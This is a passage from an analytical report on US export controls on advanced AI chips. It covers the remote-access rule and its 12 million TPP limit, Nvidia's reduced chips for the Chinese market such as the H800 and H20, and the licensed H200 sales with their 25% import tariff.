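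An allocation for each country would have capped the computing power that Chinese firms could rent or smuggle there, without BIS having to identify the final customers. But it would also have restricted buyers with no connection to China in countries outside the group of allies, such as India, Switzerland and Poland. SIA (2025), the American chip industry's trade association, complained that BIS had written the rule without formally consulting companies. It called the approach "poorly calibrated" and disputed BIS's assurance that the rule would not affect the vast majority of AI technology.

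Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. On May 13 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, and it took 18 months to issue a replacement. In the meantime it kept the older controls and added a warning about renting access to chips. Supplying chips to a data center that trains AI models for Chinese companies became a red flag, meaning that the seller should check for links to weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A foreign company that trained such models could be added to the Entity List, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). The warning did not create a general license requirement for renting.

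BIS's decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule also created doubt about the ownership test. For the strongest chips, BIS had moved that test into the same part of the regulations as the new worldwide license requirement. Once BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, exporters asked whether they still needed a license to sell to a Chinese company's subsidiary in a country such as Malaysia. In its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated May 31, BIS answered that they did, because the ownership test was older than the rule. It added that genuine data center operators could keep using the chips they already had until further notice. In June, BIS confirmed in its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) that the answer covered servers as well as chips.

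### How Chinese firms rented chips abroad

A Chinese developer can train a model without bringing any chips into China by renting computing power in a foreign data center, sending its training data over the network and downloading the finished model. As the controls tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly appeared among the ten largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Smugglers probably took some of those chips on to China, but renting was attractive because it seemed legal.

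Nvidia booked $104 billion of revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, 72% more than a year earlier, according to The National's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to South-East Asia amid US crackdown* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. This figure overstates sales in the region because the subsidiary also records some sales to Taiwan and China. It also includes chips that no Chinese company used.

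Moonshot, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, dropped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, through an Indonesian data center, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Aolani, a cloud company in Singapore, planned to lease advanced computing power to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Bank credit for that project was about $500 million, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia amid scrutiny over China links*.

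The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on foreign data centers than other Chinese developers, which train on a mix of Nvidia and domestic chips (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026).

### The limit of 12 million TPP

The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule took effect on November 19, 2026. In its press release, BIS (2026) credits the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule. The rule formally ends the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

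The main provision applies to 3A090 chips other than separate high-bandwidth memory, and to servers that contain them. A seller needs a license if it knows the hardware is going to a data center, in any foreign country, that gives companies from D:5 countries or Macau access to more than 12 million TPP in total. BIS reviews applications case by case, and no license exception is available.

A group of 757 H100s comes to 11,984,824 TPP, just under the limit, and one more chip takes it to 12,000,656. National Law Review works out the same sum for other products:

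| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units that exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

On 757 H100s, the training run in the first section's example would take about 240 days, and a run ten times as large would take more than six years. A Chinese developer could use this much capacity to adapt an existing model or serve customers, but could not train a new flagship model in any useful time.

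The Indonesian deal was probably well above the limit. Even at $10 an hour per chip, a high price for a long contract, $150 million would pay for 15 million chip-hours. That is about 570 chips running continuously for three years, compared with the 333 B200s that fit under the limit.

The new limit counts only the capacity that a data center provides to companies from D:5 countries and Macau, so a Polish cloud company without such customers can now import any number of chips. The AI Diffusion Rule's yearly allowance capped what a foreign buyer could import for any purpose. WilmerHale calls the new limit notably low and points out that the allowance was more than twice as high, but the two numbers measure different things.

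### Splitting the work between sites

To keep customers from staying under the limit by renting a little from each of several data centers, BIS counts "linked data centers" together. These are sites connected by a network, physically or digitally, that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system. Whether data centers are linked depends on their wiring and the software that schedules the work. Common ownership alone is not enough, according to AnJie Broad.

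A Chinese company might therefore rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators. Without fast links between the sites, its 7,000 chips could not easily train a single large model. They could still answer users' questions, run many small experiments or generate the attempted answers that reinforcement learning needs. The limit obstructs large training runs far more than it does inference.

An older test can require a license even for small sites. According to Holland & Knight, BIS now reads the 2023 phrase "for an entity" to include any data center where a Chinese company is the exclusive or primary remote user, meaning it uses more than half of the computing power. If a Chinese customer rents 240 of a site's 400 H100s, it uses only 3.8 million TPP but 60% of the site, so on BIS's reading the export of those chips needed a license. A customer renting 760 H100s at a site with 100,000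 would be far below half but still exceed the new limit. To avoid both tests, a Chinese company has to be a small customer of large operators.

It is also unclear, according to AnJie Broad, whether the rule's 12 million TPP threshold applies to each Chinese customer or to all of them together. If three unrelated Chinese companies each rent 300 H100s in the same data center, each has access to about 4.7 million TPP, but together they have 14.2 million. The operator would need a license only if the threshold applies to their combined capacity. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises operators to track capacity for each group of related customers, which fits the per-customer reading. Adding up the capacity of all Chinese customers would be safer for the operator.

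The rule does not cover data centers inside the United States, National Law Review notes, because chips installed there have not left the country. This rule would not stop a Chinese company from renting 10,000 H100s in Virginia, which is odd given that it is meant to keep Chinese developers from training advanced models on American chips. One practical defense is that US authorities can inspect an American operator, or order it to stop, much more easily than a foreign one.

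### What sellers must find out

The license requirement depends on what the seller knows. In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and a seller can't avoid knowledge by choosing not to ask. BIS expects sellers to obtain information about how the data center checks its customers and to be able to show it to the government. A server maker that sells to a cloud company in Frankfurt has to learn something about that company's customers. If the cloud company won't or can't provide this information, BIS presumes the seller knows of a forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

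The checks must cover direct and indirect ownership or control by people or companies in D:5 countries or Macau. BIS wants to prevent Chinese groups from avoiding the rule by spinning off or restructuring their foreign businesses. But control is a broader test than where a company is headquartered, and Holland & Knight thinks BIS may be stretching "ultimate parent" to include it. A Singapore company with an independent board and a Chinese investor who can veto its decisions would be hard to classify.

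The rule also applies to indirect customers. If a Japanese company rents the chips and trains a model for a Chinese company, the capacity counts as Chinese.

A data center can need a license after its chips are delivered. For example, it might buy chips to serve local banks and two years later rent a large part of them to Alibaba. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS treats that change of use as a new transfer, so the operator needs a license even if it had no part in the original import. Sellers that ship without a license must warn their customers about this, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Building the chips into a foreign server doesn't avoid the license requirement. US law normally disregards a small share of American parts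 in a foreign product, but BIS has removed that allowance for this purpose.

### The deadline of February 17, 2027

Data centers that were already supplying large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies when the rule came out have 90 days from November 19 to get a license or "face future export restrictions". BIS confirmed the February 17, 2027 deadline in guidance on December 1, according to VOA. AnJie Broad says an operator must hold the license by then, and a pending application is not enough.

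In late November, operators complained that they did not know how to apply. One executive at a cloud provider told the Financial Times that the lack of guidance was causing "sheer chaos in the region". By December 5, BIS had posted answers to common questions and instructions for some of the required reports, noting that the instructions may change. The rule remains open to public comment until January 19, 2027.

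The exemption for commercial recommender systems covers only software that ranks, filters or suggests existing products or content, and the supplier has to report the arrangement to BIS. Software that generates text, images or code does not qualify. If a social media company uses a cluster to recommend videos during the day and train a chatbot at night, the whole arrangement needs a license once it passes the limit. Katten found a contradiction between the rule, which exempts these systems, and BIS's introduction to it, which suggests that existing operators may continue for 90 days and then need a license. Katten advises companies to confirm that the exemption is available before they rely on it.

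### Five more countries, and the United Arab Emirates

The November rule also bases license requirements on destination, the oldest of the tests. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a license because BIS sees a high risk that the chips will be diverted. The requirement covers purchases of any size, even if the buyer has no Chinese customers. For each application, BIS considers the country's own export controls and its cooperation with the bureau. The Commerce Department can add other countries, and it has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with measures such as import restrictions. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centers there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports.

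Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement, as long as the supplier files monthly reports. An American cloud company can equip a data center in Malaysia without a license, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply. BIS can argue that it has more power over American companies if they break the rules, but the exemption also gives them a commercial advantage in a fast-growing market. The advantage does not extend to Chinese customers, because the 12 million TPP limit also applies to American operators abroad.

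On July 10, 2026, BIS removed the United Arab Emirates from one of the country groups that had needed licenses since 2023, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). In *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), BIS justified the change by citing the country's status as a major US defense partner. The Emirati government and approved companies can now buy advanced chips without a license, in line with a May 2025 AI agreement between the US and the UAE (BIS, 2026). Other buyers in the country still need a license.

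The table shows how the tests combine for a shipment of B200s, which exceed the January 2026 performance limits for licensed sales to China.

| Buyer | License for the shipment |
|---|---|
| Company in China | Yes, with a presumption of denial |
| German subsidiary of a Chinese company | Yes, with a presumption of denial |
| Malaysian cloud company | Yes, case by case |
| American company's data center in Malaysia | No, but the supplier reports monthly |
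| German company | No |
| Approved company in the United Arab Emirates | No |
| Other company in the United Arab Emirates | Yes |

Each "No" becomes a "Yes" if the seller knows that the data center supplies more than 12 million TPP to companies from D:5 countries or Macau.

### Does BIS have the authority?

Export law lets BIS control goods, software and technology. WilmerHale doubts that it clearly covers a service that a foreign company provides with chips it already owns. BIS seems to have had doubts too, because it supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let it restrict foreign adversaries' access to chips through cloud computing. The bill has some support in both parties but has not become law. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

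BIS has a stronger legal case when a seller ships new chips to a data center, which is an ordinary export with a condition on its use, than when the chips left the United States years ago and only the customer has changed. A foreign operator would still take a risk by challenging BIS in court, because a data center needs new chips every few years and BIS can refuse to license them.

BIS also maintains that the 2023 rule always covered data centers where a Chinese company used more than half of the computing power. This claim about the past is harder to defend, and Morrison Foerster calls such assertions contestable. The word "for" can be read as BIS reads it, but BIS had advised that computing services were outside its regulations. In May 2025 it described training models for Chinese companies as a red flag for military uses, not as something that already needed a license. BIS has told companies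 that broke the requirement to report themselves. Those that relied on its earlier statements have a reasonable complaint, and they must now decide whether to report something they thought was legal.

### First effects

Within days, Nvidia told manufacturers such as Dell and Supermicro to stop shipping its servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia while it worked out how to comply, the Financial Times reported on November 26. The newspaper's sources did not know whether the halt was temporary. Some banks stopped issuing credit for Aolani's project, and ByteDance may drop the deal. Billions of dollars of investment in Malaysian and Indonesian data centers are at risk, according to the Free Press Journal's *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments To 4 South-East Asian Countries*.

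Moonshot expects its usual six months between major releases to grow to a year or more if it loses all its foreign computing power. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, and the next flagship could slip to about the middle of 2027. These estimates come from one unnamed person with knowledge of the company's operations. The rule is less strict than the complete cutoff they assume, because Moonshot can still rent computing power up to the limit and its suppliers can apply for licenses above it. Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, might delay its GLM-5.5 model into 2027, partly because of the rule. The model was already late because American companies had become better at stopping distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers.

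Moonshot is now looking for more computing power in Europe. The 12 million TPP limit applies there too, but European data centers can buy chips without a license, so BIS has fewer chances to examine them in advance. That leaves much of the checking to European cloud companies and their suppliers. Katten advises them to screen customers' owners, forbid resale to restricted companies and reserve the right to audit and cut off customers. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) warns lenders that a delayed or refused license could reduce a data center's revenue and the value of the chips that secure its loans. Even a European operator with no Chinese customers has to document this for its suppliers, because failing to answer their questions counts against the sale.

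## Chips redesigned for the Chinese market

Chinese companies could also buy versions of American chips that fell outside the limits, which was simpler than renting computing power abroad. Since 2022 Nvidia has several times reduced the performance of a chip it could not freely sell in China until it was under the limits, then put that version on the Chinese market. AMD and Intel have done the same on a smaller scale. Each time, the company's choice of which property to cut affected what buyers could do with the chip.

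### Slower links: the A800 and H800

Nvidia put the A800 into production in the third quarter of 2022, the same quarter BIS told the company that it needed licenses to export the A100 to China. The A800 differs from the A100 only in its chip-to-chip links, which Nvidia slowed just enough to take the chip outside the October 2022 limits.

The H800 followed in March 2023. Nvidia kept the H100's speed on AI calculations and its 80 gigabytes of memory, but cut the speed of its links to other chips from 900 gigabytes a second to 400. It also removed nearly all of the chip's speed in 64-bit arithmetic, which is needed for scientific simulations but not for AI models.

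These links join the eight chips inside a server. Operators connect servers to one another with separate network equipment, which Nvidia did not slow down. If a chip calculates for 90 milliseconds in each training step and then exchanges 9 gigabytes with its neighbors, the exchange takes 10 milliseconds on an H100 and 22.5 on an H800, so the whole step takes 100 milliseconds on an H100 and 112.5 on an H800. In this example, the H800 trains 11% slower than the H100, although its links are 56% slower. Engineers can reduce the loss by letting the chips calculate during the exchange. The loss grows when a developer spreads a model over more chips, because the chips then exchange more data for each calculation.

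The cut slightly hindered large training runs and had almost no effect on other uses. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, later used H800s to train its best-known models.

BIS ended sales of both chips with its October 2023 rule, which dropped the link test and counted processing speed alone. The H800 had been on the market for nearly seven months by then, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. Reuters reports that the rule was partly meant to stop Nvidia and others from selling products designed to fall just below the earlier thresholds.

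### Less processing: the H20, L20 and L2

BIS announced the new limits on October 17, 2023. On November 9, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis, reported in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* that Nvidia already had samples of three replacement chips and would start mass production within a month. They wrote that they had thought the US had closed every conceivable loophole.

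The three chips sit just outside different parts of 3A090.b, the lower band of the control entry. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368, and the band starts at 2,400 for chips of its density. The L20 has a TPP of 1,912 and would be in the band if its performance density were at least 3.2, rather than about 3.1. The L2 is small and dense, but its TPP of 1,544 is below the 1,600 minimum for both 3A090.a and 3A090.b. The L20 is just under the density limit and far below the better-known TPP limit of 4,800, to which Guru3D, a hardware news site, attributed its design.

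The L20 and L2 are slower versions of the L40 and L4, cards for running smaller models. Nvidia kept their memory unchanged. They use ordinary graphics memory and have no fast links to other chips, so they were never well suited to training large models.

The H20 is the most important of these chips. It has 41% fewer cores than the H100, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*, which takes the core count from a benchmark listing because Nvidia had not disclosed it. Switching off 41% of the cores would leave 59% of the H100's total processing performance, but the H20 has only 15%. Nvidia must therefore also have limited the AI arithmetic of each remaining core to about a quarter of its normal speed. To compensate, Nvidia gave the H20 96 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 in the first H100s, as well as faster memory and full-speed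 links, which the 2023 limits did not restrict.

### The same model on two servers

A comparison of eight-chip servers shows that the cut affects some kinds of work more than others. The 70-billion-parameter training run in the first section takes 10,000 H100s about 18 days if each chip sustains 40% of its peak speed. At the same 40%, 10,000 H20s would need about four months. Finishing in 18 days would take about 67,000 H20s, and keeping that many chips working together is a hard engineering problem.

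Now suppose a company runs the finished model, stored at one byte per parameter, to answer users. For every conversation, the server also has to store intermediate results about each earlier token and reread them for each new token it writes. In a typical model of this size, these results take up about 5.2 gigabytes for a 16,000-token conversation.

| | Eight H100s | Eight H20s |
|---|---|---|
| Total memory | 640 GB | 768 GB |
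| Left after loading the model | 570 GB | 698 GB |
| Long conversations that fit | 108 | 133 |
| Time to read the whole memory once | 24 ms | 24 ms |
| Time for the arithmetic, at 40% of peak | 2.4 ms | 20 ms |
| Tokens per second, all users | about 4,500 | about 5,500 |

Each time a server reads through its memory, it writes one token for every conversation, and it can do the arithmetic during the read. The H20s take about eight times as long as the H100s to do the arithmetic, partly because they serve more conversations, but still finish before the read ends. Memory reading time therefore limits both servers, and the H20s come out about 22% ahead because they hold more conversations. This matches published estimates from Patel and colleagues and IFP, which both put the H20 about 20% ahead of the H100 in running language models.

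With conversations of only 1,000 tokens, arithmetic limits the speed instead, and the H100 server is almost seven times as fast. The H20 is also much slower at processing a long document before generating an answer, since that step is mostly arithmetic. It is therefore best suited to reasoning models and software agents, which generate long outputs and keep a lot of text in memory.

### Gaming and workstation cards

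Only one limit applies to gaming cards, a TPP of 4,800, which the RTX 4090 exceeds. Nvidia therefore introduced the RTX 4090D in China around the beginning of 2024, with 11% fewer cores, a TPP of about 4,700 and the same memory as the original. A year later it released the RTX 5090D, which has all the cores of the RTX 5090 but is 29% slower on AI calculations, lowering its TPP from about 6,700 to 4,750. Games run much the same on the RTX 5090 and the 5090D because Nvidia slowed only the calculations that TPP measures.

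The Financial Times reported that Intel had told Chinese customers that the license requirement began at a memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's filings give no figure for the limit in the April 2025 letter. The RTX 5090D has a bandwidth of 1,792 gigabytes a second. In August 2025 Nvidia replaced it in China with a version that has less memory and a bandwidth of 1,344.

The RTX 6000D, a cut-down workstation and server card, appeared the same summer. It uses graphics memory instead of high-bandwidth memory and has a reported bandwidth of 1,398 gigabytes a second. Architects' Tech Alliance's *Analysis of Nvidia's China‑Specific Cut‑Down GPUs* identifies it as the B40, a name that had circulated earlier for an unreleased product for the Chinese market. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) reports that Chinese regulators banned imports of the RTX 6000D and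 the H20 in the second half of 2025, ostensibly to promote domestic chips.

Ordinary gaming and workstation cards still reach China. Nvidia (2026) wrote in its August 2026 quarterly report that it could ship these uncontrolled products there. It also disclosed that the French competition authority is questioning whether gaming and data center chips are separate categories, and warned that the inquiry may affect export controls on gaming products sold in Europe.

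### AMD and Intel

Intel's Gaudi 2 accelerator has 24 network ports of 100 gigabits a second each, for a total of 600 gigabytes a second counting both directions, exactly the limit set in October 2022. The Chinese version, launched in July 2023, has 21 ports and a total of 525 gigabytes a second. For the next generation, Gaudi 3, Intel listed Chinese versions with a lower power limit and the same memory. That memory's bandwidth, 3,700 gigabytes a second, was far above the reported 2025 limit.

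Bloomberg reported in March 2024 that US officials considered a chip AMD had adapted for China too powerful to sell without a license. AMD's later MI308 needed a license from April 2025, and the company warned investors of charges of up to $800 million. The MI308 then came under the same 15% revenue arrangement as the H20. AMD reported about $390 million of MI308 sales to China in the last quarter of 2025, several times what Nvidia earned from licensed H20s.

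### The B30A

Unlike the other chips, Nvidia did not design the proposed B30A to stay under an export limit. It would have one of the two dies in the B300, the most powerful chip in Nvidia's Blackwell generation. MUFG's *AI Chart Weekly* (2025), a bank's chart pack, lists the B30A at a TPP of 30,000, more than six times the 4,800 limit. Nvidia could therefore sell it in China only with US government approval.

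In August 2025 President Trump said Nvidia might sell China a Blackwell chip that was 30 to 50% slower than the standard one, according to the Ukrainian technology site Mezha's *NVIDIA розробляє новий та швидший чип для Китаю на архітектурі Blackwell*. Nvidia planned to give Chinese customers samples by the end of that month. But the administration decided against the sale that November, and as of November 2026 it had never agreed to Nvidia's request to sell Blackwell chips in China, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

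IFP had objected to the B30A in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), which notes that the chip would reportedly give half the B300's performance for half the price, so a buyer could order twice as many. IFP calculated that a B30A training cluster would cost about 20% more than an equally powerful B300 cluster, a difference that a large company or a government subsidy could easily cover. The same objection applies to any limit on single chips, as long as buyers can connect them well and afford the electricity.

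### Specifications

Each cell gives the Chinese version's figure first, then the full version's. The TPP figures for the graphics cards come from Nvidia's advertised AI speeds, without the doubling for zero-skipping. The B30A's specifications were not final. Some other tables list a lower TPP for the B300, about 54,000.

| Chinese version (full version) | TPP | Memory bandwidth, GB/s | Memory, GB | Links to other chips, GB/s |
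|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 (A100) | 4,992 / 4,992 | 2,039 / 2,039 | 80 / 80 | 400 / 600 |
| H800 (H100) | 15,832 / 15,832 | 3,350 / 3,350 | 80 / 80 | 400 / 900 |
| H20 (H100) | 2,368 / 15,832 | 4,000 / 3,350 | 96 / 80 | 900 / 900 |
| L20 (L40) | 1,912 / 2,896 | 864 / 864 | 48 / 48 | None |
| L2 (L4) | 1,544 / 1,940 | 300 / 300 | 24 / 24 | None |
| RTX 4090D (RTX 4090) | 4,700 / 5,300 | 1,008 / 1,008 | 24 / 24 | None |
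| RTX 5090D (RTX 5090) | 4,750 / 6,700 | 1,792 / 1,792 | 32 / 32 | None |
| RTX 6000D (RTX Pro 6000) | No firm figure | 1,398 / 1,597 | 84 / 96 | None |
| B30A (B300) | 30,000 / 60,000 | 4,000 / 8,000 | 144 / 288 | Not final / 1,800 |

### The H20's sales history

The H20 sold well at first. By April 2025 there were roughly a million in China, according to IFP, and ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered about 1.3 million more for $16 billion, or about $12,300 per chip.

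The license requirement of April 9, 2025 stopped those deliveries. For the quarter that ended on April 27, Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales and a $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and supplies it had committed to buy. The Decoder reports that Nvidia also had to forgo $2.5 billion of planned shipments, and that its adjusted gross margin was 61% but would have been 71.3% without the charge.

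The US government reversed its position that summer and began granting licenses in August. Officials expected the government to receive 15% of the revenue in return. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors in late August that the government "has not published a regulation codifying such requirement", Fortune (2025) reported. Nvidia had sold no H20s to China in the preceding quarter, though it had gained $180 million from selling some of the stock elsewhere. It estimated that it could ship another $2 billion to $5 billion worth if the political issues were resolved, but left that out of its forecast. Nvidia also warned that any such request for a share of revenue could expose it to lawsuits and help competitors that had no similar arrangement, according to a second Fortune (2025) article.

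H20 sales in the following quarter were only about $50 million because of politics and growing competition in China, according to VectorShift's summary of the November 2025 earnings call. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) puts total revenue under the August licenses at about $60 million. The government's 15% of that would be $9 million, very little for an arrangement that drew so much criticism.

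Meanwhile, after members of Congress proposed mandatory tracking features for exported chips, the Chinese government publicly asked whether the H20 had built-in vulnerabilities. Nvidia denied that it did, but wrote in its annual report that the question had discouraged customers. The government also encouraged companies to buy from Chinese competitors. On September 15, 2025, China's antitrust regulators published a preliminary finding that Nvidia had discriminated against Chinese customers by offering them degraded products. Nvidia had degraded the products to comply with US law, but the regulators considered the discrimination a breach of the conditions on which China had approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, a maker of network equipment.

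A Chinese government agency has also endorsed standards for computing performance per watt and per unit of memory bandwidth in new and renovated data centers. The H20 combines fast memory with a weak processor, so it has about an eighth of the H100's TPP per unit of memory bandwidth. A minimum for that ratio would exclude the H20 almost by design, even if the United States allowed its export.

By August 2026 Nvidia was telling investors that Chinese restrictions had left it unable to sell its H20 inventory. On November 17 Kress, by then interim chief executive, announced that the company had stopped shipping all licensed Hopper-generation chips, including the H20, to China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. She gave no reason. The H20 is among the chips that Washington allows for vetted Chinese buyers, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia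 stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*, so Nvidia could still apply for licenses.

### Compliance or circumvention?

Nvidia's defenders can argue that BIS invited chips like the H20 by publishing numerical thresholds, which let sellers work out which products they may sell. BIS could have stopped the H20 with a letter at any time, as it had done with the A100 in 2022, but waited 17 months after the chip became public. In its annual report, Nvidia rejects the allegation that it satisfies "the letter but not the 'spirit'" of the regulations.

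In *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports*, Leicht argues that the H20 respected the spirit of the export controls because it was a chip for deploying AI models, not developing them. In this view, American policy was meant to keep China from building its own frontier models, the most capable of their time, not to stop its economy from using AI. An adversary that could buy only H20s would lack the hardware to build a competitive frontier model. Banning them would suggest that Washington wants to hold back Chinese growth in general.

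The critics answer that model development now uses inference for reinforcement learning and for generating synthetic training data, and that more inference capacity lets a model reason longer and often better. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* adds that China's fragmented computing infrastructure hampers big training runs, but that the shift toward inference makes that infrastructure more useful. The 1.3 million H20s on order in early 2025 equaled about 195,000 H100s in processing speed but more than 1.5 million in memory bandwidth.

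IFP also disputed that the sales were legal. A separate US rule requires a license for chips, even ones outside 3A090, that will go into a "supercomputer" in China. IFP calculates that a site with more than about 2,700 H20s would qualify. To stay below that number, the three buyers would have had to spread their order over nearly 500 data centers. Tencent's publications suggested that it had already trained a large model, Hunyuan-Large, on H20s. IFP thought it theoretically possible but very unlikely that the buyers had stayed within the rule. Shortly after IFP published its analysis, Nvidia disclosed the H20 license requirement and reported that the government had cited the same supercomputer risk.

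The A800 and H800 are the hardest to defend, because the controls were aimed at training and these chips kept all the processing speed that training needs. The H20 reflected a reasonable reading of the rules in November 2023, when it was poor at training and few people yet expected inference to matter so much. It became harder to justify over the next year, as reasoning models arrived and orders grew. Chinese companies also had A800s, H800s and rented capacity abroad, so every H20 used for inference freed a better chip for training. Leicht's argument wrongly assumes that they had only H20s.

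Nvidia would probably have been foolish not to design to the limit, since a competitor could have done so. BIS is mainly responsible for the gap, because it chose a measure that left out memory and then took well over a year to correct it. IFP suggested two remedies: controlling every data center chip that shares a package with restricted high-bandwidth memory, or limiting memory bandwidth directly. BIS has since adopted versions of the second. The RTX 6000D shows how designers respond, because its graphics memory would escape the first remedy and its bandwidth was just below the reported limit of the second.

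### The cost of a separate product line

A Chinese version costs relatively little to design, because Nvidia can switch off parts of an existing chip, but it is still expensive to make. The H20 uses a die as large as the H100's, with nearly half of its cores disabled, and Patel and colleagues note that it needs the same scarce advanced packaging. IFP argued in 2025 that Nvidia could sell everything it produced, so every H20 took up manufacturing capacity that could have gone to stronger chips for American and allied buyers. Some H20s may have come from dies too defective to be used in H100s, which would reduce the lost capacity, but they would still have used up memory and packaging.

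The larger problem is the risk of holding a product that only one country wants. If Nvidia cannot ship an H100 to one buyer, it can sell it to another, but buyers outside China had little reason to choose an H20, as the $4.5 billion charge and the small recovery from sales elsewhere suggest. Nvidia's annual report describes the risk in general terms, saying that new controls may already restrict a new product by the time it is ready. The A800, H800, H20 and RTX 5090D all lost their market that way within about a year and a half of reaching it.

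Since 2025 Nvidia has also needed Beijing's consent to sell chips in China. Chinese regulators may object to a chip weak enough to meet US limits as a degraded product, while a chip strong enough to interest Chinese buyers needs a US license. In August 2026 the company told investors that it could not create a competitive data center product for wide distribution in China that both governments would approve.

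## Licensed sales of the H200 and MI325X

By late 2025 Nvidia could sell almost none of its reduced-capability chips in China. The US government then moved to let Chinese companies buy older American chips with their full capability, but only under license. President Trump announced on December 8, 2025 that he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, according to the law firm Pillsbury. BIS issued a rule implementing the announcement on January 15, 2026.

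Nvidia's Blackwell chips already outperformed the H200, but the H200 was still a large step up for Chinese buyers, with 6.7 times the H20's TPP and 20% more memory bandwidth. Until January, BIS reviewed license applications for the H200 under a presumption of denial, which effectively banned its sale to China.

### What an exporter has to certify

The rule covers chips below 21,000 TPP and changes only how BIS reviews license applications. BIS considers an application case by case if the exporter makes a long list of certifications, and otherwise still presumes denial.

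The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay any US customer's order, and that making the chips will not take factory capacity away from similar or better chips for US users. This is difficult to promise during a shortage, because TSMC makes the H200 on the same family of processes as Nvidia's Blackwell chips and could often have used the same capacity for a Blackwell order.

Exports of a chip to China and Macau also can't exceed half of what the seller has shipped to US customers for use in the United States, counted from the chip's first sale to the date of the application. If US customers had received two million H200s, for example, exports could reach one million. A chip that sold well in the United States for two years therefore starts with a large allowance, which then grows slowly because American companies have moved on to newer chips that don't count toward it.

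Before each shipment leaves, an independent laboratory must test a sample of the chips in the United States. The laboratory must be headquartered there and have no financial stake in the buyer or the seller. It checks that TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory size are no higher than the exporter declared. This guards against a more powerful chip being shipped as an H200, but it can't show where a chip goes after it arrives.

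In the remaining certifications, the exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military or weapons use, describe the buyer's physical security, and explain how the buyer screens its customers. If the buyer rents out computing power, as Alibaba and Tencent do, the exporter must list the intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. The buyer also may not share the weights of models trained on the chips with anyone the license does not name, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, that would stop Alibaba, which publishes the weights of many of its models, from releasing those of any model it trained on licensed H200s.

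The exporter does not have access to much of this information. Gibson Dunn's *The Trump Administration’s New Tariffs on and Export Licensing Requirements* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that only the manufacturer knows total US sales, and that Chinese law may forbid a buyer from sharing its customer list. The firm expected only a handful of companies to use the new policy.

The policy also applies only to chips shipped from the United States to China or Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for the same chips if they ship from a third country, or if the buyer is a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad. An Alibaba application for H200s would therefore have some chance of approval if the chips were going to Shanghai, but would probably be denied if they were going to its data center in Malaysia. Gibson Dunn notes that BIS did not explain this difference in treatment.

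### How the government collects 25 percent

In his December announcement, Trump wrote that "25% will be paid to the United States of America". The government could not easily charge Nvidia for the license, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and export control law forbids fees for license applications. It imposed a tariff on imports instead.

The licensing rule makes this possible by requiring the chips to ship from the United States. TSMC makes them in Taiwan, so the exporter must bring them to the United States, where the laboratory tests them. The White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), a proclamation of January 14, puts a 25% duty on these imports. Importers can normally reclaim most of the duty on goods they later export, but the proclamation rules out refunds. An importer therefore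 pays $5,000 on a China-bound chip declared at $20,000.

U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Section 232 Import Duties on Semiconductors and their Derivative Products* (2026) gives two narrow performance bands for the duty:

| | TPP | Memory bandwidth, GB/s | Chip it catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| First band | 14,000 to 17,500 | 4,500 to 5,000 | H200 |
| Second band | 20,800 to 21,100 | 5,800 to 6,200 | MI325X |

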